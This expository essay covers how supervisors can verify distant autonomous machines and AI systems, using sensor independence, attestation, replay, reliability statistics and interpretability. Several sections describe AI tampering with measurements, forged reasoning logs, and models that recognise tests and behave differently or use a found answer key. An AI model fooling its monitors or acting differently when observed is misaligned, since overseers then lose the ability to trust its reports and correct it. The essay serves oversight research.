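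ESA's *Beagle-2 lander found on Mars* (2015) reported that only one, two or at most three panels had opened, which would explain the silence. Bridges and colleagues were more cautious, describing the shape as consistent with some or all of the panels being open. If all four had opened, the silence would need another explanation. Either way, the pictures showed that the heat shield, parachutes and airbags had worked well enough to put the lander on the ground about five kilometres from its target, which no inquiry could establish. They don't show why a panel might have stuck, and they came eleven years too late to help the lander.

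### When separate sensors fail together

SOHO had two gyroscopes that disagreed, which at least warned the operators of a problem. Operators get no such warning when two instruments are wrong in the same way, which can happen if they share a power supply, software or a data bus (the wiring that carries readings to the computer). If two sensors each miss one event in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same event once in a million. But if a fault in a shared bus also silences both during one event in 10,000, both will miss an event about 100 times as often.

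*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether having separate teams write separate software would remove the problem. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

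Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas unrelated failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. When checking whether three points lay on a line, for instance, more than one student allowed for an angle of zero at the vertex but forgot 180 degrees.

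Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded only that using several programs might bring less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was pointless. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) extends the experiment to AI programmers, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 cases. In a million further tests, two or more of the 48 failed on the same test 429 times, against an expected 115. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had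 thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from its wording, so it is uncertain whether a clearer specification would be enough to prevent such faults.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. A second opinion therefore helps against accidental faults even when it is only partly independent, but supervisors would be wrong to multiply the failure rates as though the opinions were unrelated. The calculation is useless against an AI that is trying to make the sensors agree.

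### An AI that can reach every sensor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. For each plan it considers, the AI predicts what a camera will show afterwards, and it carries out a plan whose predicted picture looks good to people. The diamond stays in place under one plan, while under another a thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture. People see the same image in both cases, but the AI could hardly have predicted the false picture without some internal representation of the trick. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report information that it represents internally but the camera doesn't show.

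Training a model to answer questions in cases simple enough for people to know the truth may not keep it honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues explain that this training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the model has worked out about the vault, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, so training on cases that people understand cannot distinguish between them.

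More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough AI might plan around them all. In a later post, the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault example, considers hiding some sensors from the AI. The AI might notice them, or infer their locations from its supervisors' past behaviour. People could instead run a new experiment afterwards, but the AI might already have tampered with the equipment. The post does not estimate how likely these failures are.

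A reader of the post replied that a model trained only on data from before a sensor existed would be unlikely to plan for it. This seems a good argument for keeping some choices open after launch. SOHO's recovery team borrowed a radio telescope from outside the mission, and supervisors of an orbital data centre could likewise vary which radars and telescopes they use. This protects their knowledge of the satellite's position but does little for their knowledge of what it computes, because almost every instrument for observing that is aboard.

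Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the vault into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to give the illusion of success. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this risk as especially relevant to AI systems that act on the physical world. The experiment's vault, however, was a short computer program holding an object called a diamond. Other lines of the program might remove the object, and three checks measured its shine, hardness and printed description. In a faked success, the program might remove the diamond, put in a rock of equal hardness and rewrite the other two checks to give the right answers.

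The researchers trained language models to predict the results of the checks, then tried to separate real successes from fakes without using the correct answers for the difficult cases. One method used cases where the checks disagreed. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, something like a failed attempt at tampering has probably occurred. The researchers looked for the pattern that such cases produce inside the model, then searched for the same pattern in cases where all the checks agreed.

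This method beat simple baselines on three of the four sets of tests but did not match a detector trained on the correct answers. It did not help on the most realistic set, where the task was to tell whether a program really worked or merely passed its tests. The models were small, and people had scripted the tampering. An AI that chose its own way to tamper might leave fewer botched attempts to learn from.

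The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the explanation inside the model for why a diamond normally appears on camera, and raising an alarm when the same picture appears for another reason. This would work without anyone foreseeing how the picture might be faked, but it depends on a precise definition of "explanation" that the group was still looking for.

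More recent work tries to get the information out of language models directly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. Reading the model's internal states also helped, but less. These results are encouraging about hidden facts in general, but the researchers had planted the secrets themselves. Supervisors of a distant machine won't know which secret to look for or whether there is one.

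*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead changes how the model is trained. The model works under evaluators who range from poorly to well informed, so that in use people can ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The method works only if the model correctly extends the pattern to an evaluator better informed than any it has met. That extrapolation is close to the gap between the translator and the simulator. Until supervisors can check this kind of extrapolation, they would do better to treat an AI's answer about tampering as a lead than as an independent observation.

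### Under the ice

The under-ice vehicle is the hard case because no outside instrument, including radar, satellites and the ship's sound equipment, can observe it during a dive. The supervisors know where and when it dived and came back. Ignoring currents, a vehicle with a top speed of one metre per second can cover at most 86 kilometres in 24 hours, so it can go no more than 43 kilometres away and return. That limit doesn't depend on the log, but it leaves a large area where the vehicle could have been.

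They can narrow this down by attaching a sealed recorder with its own battery, clock, memory and pressure sensor, and no data connection to the vehicle. Although the recorder would travel with the vehicle, it would pass the test for independence, because the vehicle could change the recorded depth only by changing its actual depth. The recorder would also need a separate watertight case, or a leak could destroy both records. If the vehicle's log describes three hours of mapping at 300 metres but the recorder shows that the vehicle spent them at 40 metres, the supervisors know within an hour or so of recovery that the log is false, which they might otherwise never discover.

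The map could still be wrong even if the depths agree, because the recorder has no sonar and many places under the ice are 300 metres deep. After the first vehicle returns, the supervisors could choose a few strips at random and send a different vehicle to survey them again. The two maps should match where the ice has not moved or melted much in between. This would test the first vehicle's report about the ice, but it would not show what else the vehicle did during its day out of contact.

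## Checking which software is running and how it decided

Radar and cameras can show where a machine is, but they reveal little about what it is computing. For that, supervisors need evidence from the machine's own electronics. They may want to know whether the approved software is loaded, whether that software produced a particular decision, or whether the software is correct. These are separate questions, since a computer can run exactly the approved software and still fail because of a bug.

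### Is the approved software loaded?

Attestation is a procedure by which a distant computer gives evidence of which software it is running. It depends on a protected chip, or a protected part of the main processor, which holds a secret key that the other software aboard cannot read. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. Before launch, the supervisors calculate a fingerprint of the approved software and note the public key that matches the chip's secret key.
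2. Whenever the computer starts, a short program in permanent memory fingerprints the next piece of software before running it. That piece fingerprints the one after it, and so on up to the AI model. The chip combines the fingerprints in a register that software can add to but not rewrite.
3. The supervisors send a random number that they have never used before.
4. The chip signs the register's contents together with the random number.
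5. The supervisors check the signature and the number, and compare the register with the value that the approved software should produce.

The random number shows that the answer is fresh. Because the computer fingerprints each program before running it, a malicious program can't remove its own fingerprint.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a correct attestation as evidence that the computer was launched with the approved software, though only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer. Attestation may miss an intruder who breaks in after start-up, because the register may not change. It would still succeed if an instruction hidden in a document changed what a language model does, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would stay the same.

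Manufacturers usually put the secret key into the chip at the factory, where somebody could keep a copy. In *Space Fabric*, Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom (2026) propose a satellite design that avoids this risk. They work for SpaceComputer, the company developing it. Two chips from different makers create their keys after launch, and both have to sign. The design also benefits from being in orbit, where attackers can hardly attach probes to the memory wiring, as they have done to defeat protected processors on the ground. But auditors can't reach the satellite either, and the design doesn't cover hardware that someone tampered with before launch.

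Creating the keys in orbit means that nobody on Earth knows which public key is the satellite's. An identical computer in a basement could offer its own. In Space Fabric, each ground station that exchanges messages with the satellite therefore signs an endorsement of its key. If up to *t* stations may be dishonest and an attacker can take over *c* radio links at a time, the satellite needs

*t + 2c + 1*

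endorsements within a short period. The links count double because an attacker could finish with one and move to another within that period. With two dishonest stations and one hijacked link, the satellite needs five.

The satellite could still relay the station's question to a computer on Earth. Rezabek and colleagues show that the station could not distinguish that computer's answer from the satellite's own, so they have to assume that an attacker has no time to relay the question. This assumption seems optimistic for a satellite with two ground stations in view, where the relay might take ten milliseconds. Distance bounding, which relies on precise timing of the reply, could detect the relay, but they consider it impractical over satellite links because delays vary. A dedicated reply circuit would remove much of the variation, if the builders included one before launch.

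Attestation in orbit seems limited so far to designs and planned demonstrations. Space Fabric has run on a small computer on the ground, and its first flight is planned for 2027, according to Payload's *SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission*. SatNews' *ESA CyberCUBE In-Orbit Laboratory Deployed via SpaceX Transporter-17 Rideshare* (2026) reports that CyberCUBE, an ESA satellite for security experiments, went into orbit on 7 July 2026.

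### Timing the reply

Many small computers have no protected chip. An operator can check one of these by giving it a calculation that covers all of its memory and timing the reply. Malicious code has to stay hidden during the calculation, and the extra work delays the reply. In *TrustCheckpoints* (2025), the calculation reads 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in random order, which takes about ten seconds. Malicious code can survive only by repeatedly moving into slower memory outside the chip, which causes a delay long enough to reveal a single hidden instruction.

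This works only if the delay from hiding is larger than the normal variation in the reply's travel time. If hiding adds a tenth of a second, the delay is easy to detect over a short cable but impossible to detect when the reply waits in a relay orbiter's memory until the next pass over Earth. Supervisors could subtract a long delay if it were constant, but long routes tend to have more places where a message can wait. The review *Remote Attestation* (2021) concludes that the timing is unreliable if the device is more than one network link away. That may be too strict, since researchers have caught tampering across ten links of a company network, but delays on a company network vary much less than those on a route through a Mars orbiter.

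The method also assumes that no other computer is helping the one being checked. A supervisor on Earth can't rule this out by unplugging the network cable, as someone at the same bench could. The obvious remedy is a small separate computer aboard that sets the calculation, times the reply and signs the result. The supervisors then have to trust that computer, though it is simpler than the one they are checking.

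### Changes that nobody made

In space, a fast particle can flip a bit in memory. One changed bit gives a completely different fingerprint, so the supervisors see the same failed check as they would after a break-in. Spacecraft computers reduce the problem by scrubbing, in which a background program reads through memory and uses spare check bits to correct errors. Gaines lists a scrubber among the lowest-priority tasks on Perseverance.

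This problem is worse for large AI models. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 1.1 trillion bits. If one bit in a trillion flipped each day and went uncorrected, a fingerprint check of the weights in memory would fail about once a day, even though the flipped bit would usually have no visible effect on the model's answers. Operators who get a false alarm every day will soon ignore it.

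Giving each small block of memory its own fingerprint would let the supervisors download only the block that failed the check. Radiation probably caused a single flipped bit in a weight, but it would not produce 300 new instructions in a row. Even one flipped bit can disable a security check if it is in the right instruction, so it would be safer to reload the approved copy in both cases and keep the damaged block as evidence.

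### Replaying a plan from Mars

A successful attestation doesn't explain why the software made a particular decision. For that, engineers can use replay, which means running the same software on the ground with the inputs the machine reported to see whether it reaches the same decision.

Perseverance's onboard planner revises its schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake, and also when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report that it has run between 5 and 55 scheduling cycles a sol, averaging about 16. Each cycle goes through many intermediate schedules. Sending them all would use too much of the downlink, so the rover sends a summary with the finished schedule, the state of every activity, and the conditions at the beginning and end of the cycle.

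Engineers load the starting conditions into a program called test_gen, which reruns the flight scheduling code and records every step. It also reconstructs the planner's forecasts of energy and power use. According to Gaines, the planner starts with the hours when people have allowed an activity and removes the times that would break a constraint. If the planner left out an observation that the scientists wanted, the replay might show that a drive blocked everything before 14:10 and that the battery forecast ruled out the rest. The engineers would then know which constraint to relax, even though the rover never sent that explanation.

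If the replayed schedule matches the one from Mars, the rover very probably ran the right code correctly on the reported inputs. A mismatch would suggest a memory error, a different version of the code or an input missing from the summary. Neither result shows that the inputs were true. If the rover's software estimated the battery's charge at 50 percent when it was really 60, the replay would also start from 50 percent, leave out the same observation and match. An intruder could exploit this by running the planner privately with different false temperatures until one produced the schedule they wanted, then reporting that temperature. The supervisors would need another source, such as a separate sensor, to detect a false input.

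The replay also covers only the scheduling. A separate program, the plan controller, checks about once a second whether an activity should start earlier or later than scheduled. The record shows when activities actually ran, but the replay won't explain why the controller changed their timing.

### Replaying a neural network

Replay is harder with a neural network because a rerun may give a different answer even if nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the same processor may change its order when it is busier. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation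 that produces 0 on one Nvidia processor and 0.0020 on another.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token influences those that follow. A tiny difference can therefore change the rest of a text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different texts.

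Researchers have responded by comparing the model's internal calculations and allowing for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large numbers least. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and accepts the result if the numbers are close enough. Checking is faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the tokens at once. In tests, the method caught every substituted model and altered prompt, including one with a short added instruction to praise tacos. It raised no false alarms when the text was generated and checked on different processors.

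The record takes about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full last layer of the example model. For a million tokens, a link of two megabits per second could send the record in 32 seconds, while the full layer would take nine hours.

A matching record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write any text they liked, run it through the approved model and send the resulting numbers, which would match perfectly. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this in which a cheaper model writes the answer. This weakness could leave a company's customers with lower-quality answers, but it also means that the whole reasoning log an AI's supervisors read could be forged.

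Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by controlling the random choice. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the machine and the checker use the same seed, a number agreed in advance, they add the same random amounts. In their experiments, the checker's copy then chose the same token as the machine more than 98 percent of the time. When it didn't, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. The checker measures how far the total for each of the machine's tokens falls below the highest total, then averages the results.

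This check detected a model with weights compressed to four bits within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the checker used different processors, the standard scoring missed the smallest changes to one of the three models, though other ways of combining the scores recovered much of the detection performance.

These tests work best against a provider that cheats constantly to save money. The supervisors of an AI agent may worry more about a single changed token, such as a "yes" where the model would have written "no". If 2 percent of tokens can differ innocently, 10,000 tokens may contain 200 harmless mismatches, and one deliberate change would be hard to find among them. An attacker could only choose between tokens with nearly equal totals, because an unlikely token would stand out, but many dangerous decisions are close enough to allow this.

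Using whole numbers removes the rounding differences altogether, because they add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses this method to get outputs that are identical to the last bit on different machines, so even one changed token would show up. But the paper shows only that machines agree when they run the software they are supposed to, and does not test the method on one that doesn't. The checker also still has to repeat the computation, and since checking everything would mean doing all the computing twice, it has to take samples.

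Cryptographers have another solution, in which the machine supplies a mathematical proof so the checker doesn't have to rerun the model. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a model with a particular fingerprint produced particular tokens from a particular prompt, using a random number from the customer. Such proofs have required a lot of computation. Ong and colleagues calculate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles models of up to 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the calculation, but an error could remain in the parts it doesn't check. Replay is also preferable for satellites because it is done on the ground, whereas a satellite has to produce a proof with its own limited power and cooling.

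### The Remote Agent deadlock

Even a perfect replay can only show that the machine followed its program. In May 1999, an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, the probe that also tested the four health tones. People gave it goals, and it made plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. Reich and Chien list Remote Agent as a forerunner of Perseverance's planner.

The experiment started on 17 May. The next morning, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine on time. The spacecraft was healthy, and the program was still running but had stopped issuing commands. The team on Earth ended the run and within hours traced the cause to a deadlock, in which two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other.

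The mistake was small. Part of the program would check whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, sleep until a signal woke it. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the signal arrived while that part was still awake and had no effect. It then went to sleep and waited for a signal that had already come. Programmers normally prevent this by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, but this program's developers had left that protection out in one place. Thousands of runs on the ground had never produced this timing.

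Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined another part of Remote Agent with a model checker, a tool that tries every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. They found five timing errors, one of which had the same form as the error that later stopped the program in flight. The developers corrected these errors, but nobody had applied the tool to the part that failed. After the failure, a group at Ames that had not heard the diagnosis quickly found the cause using formal analysis. Remote Agent ran again on 21 May and completed its remaining goals.

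Attestation would not have helped, because Deep Space 1 was running the software its team had approved. An ordinary replay would probably have run without a fault, as thousands of runs did before launch, because the recorded inputs would not have included the precise timing. The model checker could find such errors because it didn't depend on the unlucky timing occurring by chance. When engineers find a mistake, they should search the rest of the program for the same one.

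The designers of Perseverance's planner used similar reasoning to make sure it always finishes. Reich and Chien explain that they showed that each part of the scheduling takes a limited number of steps. They also replaced one calculation, a search for the right heating time, with a table.

This kind of analysis needs a precise rule, such as "no two tasks wait for each other forever". Nobody has an equally precise rule for whether a language model gives good advice, but an auditor can check where a model came from. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose entire training anyone can repeat step by step, on different hardware, to get the same weights. Its main calculations run several times slower than usual. An auditor could repeat the training to confirm that the developers used the data they published, though the model might still have learned something harmful from that data.

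### Auditing an orbital data centre

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin AI computers that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). An auditor could not enter a satellite with such computers, so some of the audit has to take place before launch. The auditor should list every processor aboard, record the serial numbers and approved fingerprints, and check that the protected chips don't already contain keys.

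The list of processors matters because attestation covers only the processors that answer challenges. A satellite could have nine processors running the approved model and a tenth, which never receives a challenge, running something else. The auditor could hardly find the tenth after launch, but can challenge the other nine at irregular times, through ground stations that the operator doesn't own. IETF's *RFC 9334*, which describes a general architecture for attestation, would call the auditor the "verifier", who judges the evidence for the people who rely on it, so customers would not have to understand the fingerprints themselves.

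To check decisions, the auditor can replay a sample on the ground. The satellite should first send fingerprints of its logs, and the auditor should choose the sample only afterwards, so that nobody aboard knows which records to falsify. If the auditor replays a fraction *f* of the answers, at random, and *k* of them are false, the chance of picking at least one false answer is

*1 − (1 − f)^k*

With a sample of 1 percent, the auditor would almost certainly pick at least one of 1,000 false answers, but would have only a 1 percent chance of picking a single false one. Sampling is therefore suitable for routine work, but the auditor should replay every decision that the satellite can't undo, such as deleting a customer's data or firing a thruster.

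Customers can make the replay more reliable because they have their own copies of the questions and answers. An agent that manages the satellite itself has no such outside record because its inputs come from sensors and programs aboard, so the auditor has the same difficulty as the engineers who replay Perseverance's schedules.

To find out whether the model was suitable in the first place, the auditor can test the same weights on the ground, preferably on the same type of processor. Those results may not stay valid for long. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which examines fairness audits, found that an audit holds only for the combinations of hardware and software it lists, and that it must be reopened when the processor or its driver (the software that operates it) changes. It also warns that if the audited company alone chooses the list, the audit certifies only that choice. An operator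 can send a new driver to a satellite in a few minutes, so the auditor needs to know beforehand and repeat the tests on the ground with the new driver.

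## What tests and records cannot show about competence and intent

An auditor who tests a model before launch wants to know about its competence and its intent. A machine is competent if it can do its task in the conditions it will meet. For example, a competent under-ice vehicle can map a ridge it has never encountered and still find its way back. Intent here means what a machine would do when it could do otherwise, whether or not it has feelings. If the model in an orbital data centre can delete a customer's files, its intent includes whether it would do so if that made its own job easier.

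Supervisors can gather useful evidence about both, but there is an argument that they can't fully verify either from a distance. It has three premises:

1. A clean record sets only a loose limit on how often a machine fails.
2. The record comes from conditions that differ from those at the destination.
3. If a machine can predict when people are watching, what they see is not a random sample of its conduct.

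All of this is also true of an AI in an office building, but people there can tolerate some uncertainty because they can step in when something looks wrong. When an AI is out of reach, its overseers have to rely on the evidence they already have.

### How little a clean record proves

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a simple formula. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials don't affect one another, the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is

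*1 − (1 − p)^n*

The chance of a clean record is therefore *(1 − p)^n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 0.05, or one in twenty, when *p* is almost exactly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 600 days without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.5 percent a day, which could mean about 18 failures over ten years.

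| Days without a failure | Highest daily failure rate the record allows | Failures in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 180 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 18 |
| 3,650 | 0.08% | 3 |
| 10,950 | 0.03% | 1 |

These are the worst rates that fit the record. The true rate may be much lower, since a perfect machine would also run for 600 days without a failure. If the machine had failed once in that time, the upper limit would rise to about 0.8 percent a day, or 29 failures in ten years.

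To show that a machine should average no more than one failure per mission, its makers have to run it without a failure for three times the length of the mission, or 30 years for a ten-year mission. Testing 20 copies at once would cut the time to 18 months but miss a fault that appears only in the fourth year, such as memory that slowly fills up.

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, and their examples include aircraft controls, where a failure can kill everyone aboard. They considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. On average, it would take 1.14 million years to see one failure when testing a single unit and 114 years when testing 10,000, and they say makers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

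Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli examined the records of one program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take some 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs as a shortcut, because such programs may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's did.

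A research mission can accept far more failures than an airliner, so the result matters mainly for rare, irreversible mistakes. To show that its chance of firing its thrusters into another satellite's path is below one in a million per day, an orbital data centre would need about 8,200 years of failure-free operation. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

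Slow systems that testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They doubt that many real systems qualify, because a slow system usually needs longer for each input. Perseverance's planner may come close, since it runs only about 16 scheduling cycles a sol. If each cycle took one second to simulate, a computer could get through 5,400 sols' worth in a day. These would be simulated sols rather than real ones, and somebody would still have to judge whether the schedules were right.

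### Test conditions and real conditions

A limit calculated from trials holds only for the mix of conditions in those trials. Suppose an under-ice vehicle always loses its way beneath smooth, featureless ice. It encountered no such ice in 600 trial days, but encounters it on one day in 20 at the destination. The 0.5 percent limit on its failure rate was correct for the trial site, but the rate at the destination is 5 percent. Similarly, Perseverance had been on Mars for more than three and a half years when it drove onto the bland ground where its odometry failed.

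*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap": new systems have had too little testing for anyone to trust them, so they get few chances to be tested in orbit. The paper proposes making ground tests more realistic one step at a time. In its example, a small neural network had to keep a satellite's sensor on target without letting it point within 45 degrees of the Sun. The team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, then ten with the network on the flight processor, and then eight with a copy of the satellite's control board connected as well. The flight-processor tests exposed a mistake in calculating the pointing commands and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

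In orbit, the network behaved much as it had on the ground. This is encouraging, though the physics of pointing a satellite is well understood. Hobbs and colleagues also made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position in the simulations. Nobody could have known that position precisely beforehand, so they expect ground tests to predict trends and rough limits. There is no comparable simulation of the water beneath an unexplored ice shelf, or of everything customers might ask an orbital data centre to do.

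### When the machine can tell that people are watching

The rule of three also requires the observed days to be a fair sample of all days. They aren't if the machine can detect when it is being observed and behaves differently at those times. A distant machine can often detect this because it needs the timetable of contact windows to schedule its transmissions.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured a related ability in language models, telling tests from real use. It showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript it asked the model questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. For each model it used up to five questions from a pool of 20, keeping those that best brought out the model's ability. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript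 as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Even the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are now several releases old. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, which is the more relevant figure for an AI-run machine.

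These scores show what models can do when asked directly, assuming they answer honestly. They don't show whether a model considers the question unprompted. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. When Li and colleagues compared six models as both writers and judges, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites results from an Anthropic tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The tool found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and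 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations.

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour under test minus its rate in ordinary use. They prove that an average score can't reveal this difference. For example, a model that behaves well in every test and never in real use scores one half when averaged over equal numbers of tests and real tasks. A model that behaves well half the time in both settings gets the same score.

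In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developers have promised to keep the rate in real use below 10 percent. If scheming is 20 percentage points less common in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25 percent, and the developers have broken their promise even though the test result seemed to support it.

Those percentages are invented, but some evidence suggests the effect is real. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being tested led to less. Recognising a test can also make measurements of competence unreliable. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, had worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

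It is unclear how much test recognition changes the behavior of the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's investigators linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But according to cheema, the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test recognition changed those choices. The complaint is fair, because supervisors can't correct a test result for recognition without that information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

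### How supervisors can get better evidence

Testing is still useful despite these premises, and supervisors can make each one less true. They can start with tasks where failure does little harm and extend the machine's freedom gradually, as Perseverance's team did with the onboard planner. An under-ice vehicle might begin with one-hour dives near the ice edge, then go farther and stay longer. Each stage predicts performance in the next better than a test tank would predict performance under an ice shelf. But the number of dives is still small, and 30 dives without a failure at one stage are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 percent per dive. This approach also gives better evidence of competence than of intent, because a model that behaves well with little power may not do so with more.

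Overseers can also review records later, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring and uses for its models' work inside the company. For a machine within reach, this is a poor substitute for live supervision if the reviewers arrive after the damage. Much less is lost when the machine is out of reach, because someone watching live couldn't have corrected it in time anyway. If simple, separate software records everything the machine does, people can review what happened during a communications blackout once it ends. This can deter or expose repeated misconduct, but it won't prevent a single irreversible act.

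If the supervisors then pick the days to examine closely at random and without notice, those days are a fair sample again. This works well for records of real tasks, but staged checks are harder because the model may recognise them. OpenAI researchers (Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed building checks from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the original model's style still influenced whether judges took a conversation for a test, even with the last nine messages replaced. They recommend using material from the same family of models. Supervisors of a distant machine could go further and build checks from situations the machine has reported.

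A more drastic solution is to use a simpler machine. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof is practical only if engineers design a system with proof in mind. Hobbs and colleagues find that the methods available for neural networks work only for small problems over short periods, which rules out most spacecraft control. Perseverance's planner is simple enough for such analysis, but it may miss a better schedule. Where a simple program can do the job tolerably well, this tradeoff seems worthwhile, because it leaves hardly any question about the program's intent.

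### Reading a model's internal activity

Many jobs are too varied for a simple program. For these, supervisors might look inside the model for evidence of what it is trying to do. Leading groups in interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal workings, have recently lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems.

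Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim for a full understanding of how a model works and now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

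Distance adds a practical difficulty, because a large model's internal activity is far too bulky to transmit. Supervisors can instead replay the machine's reported inputs on their own copy of the model and read the internal activity there. Rounding differences between processors should matter little for this purpose, but replay would still fail if the reported inputs were false or the machine were running a different model.

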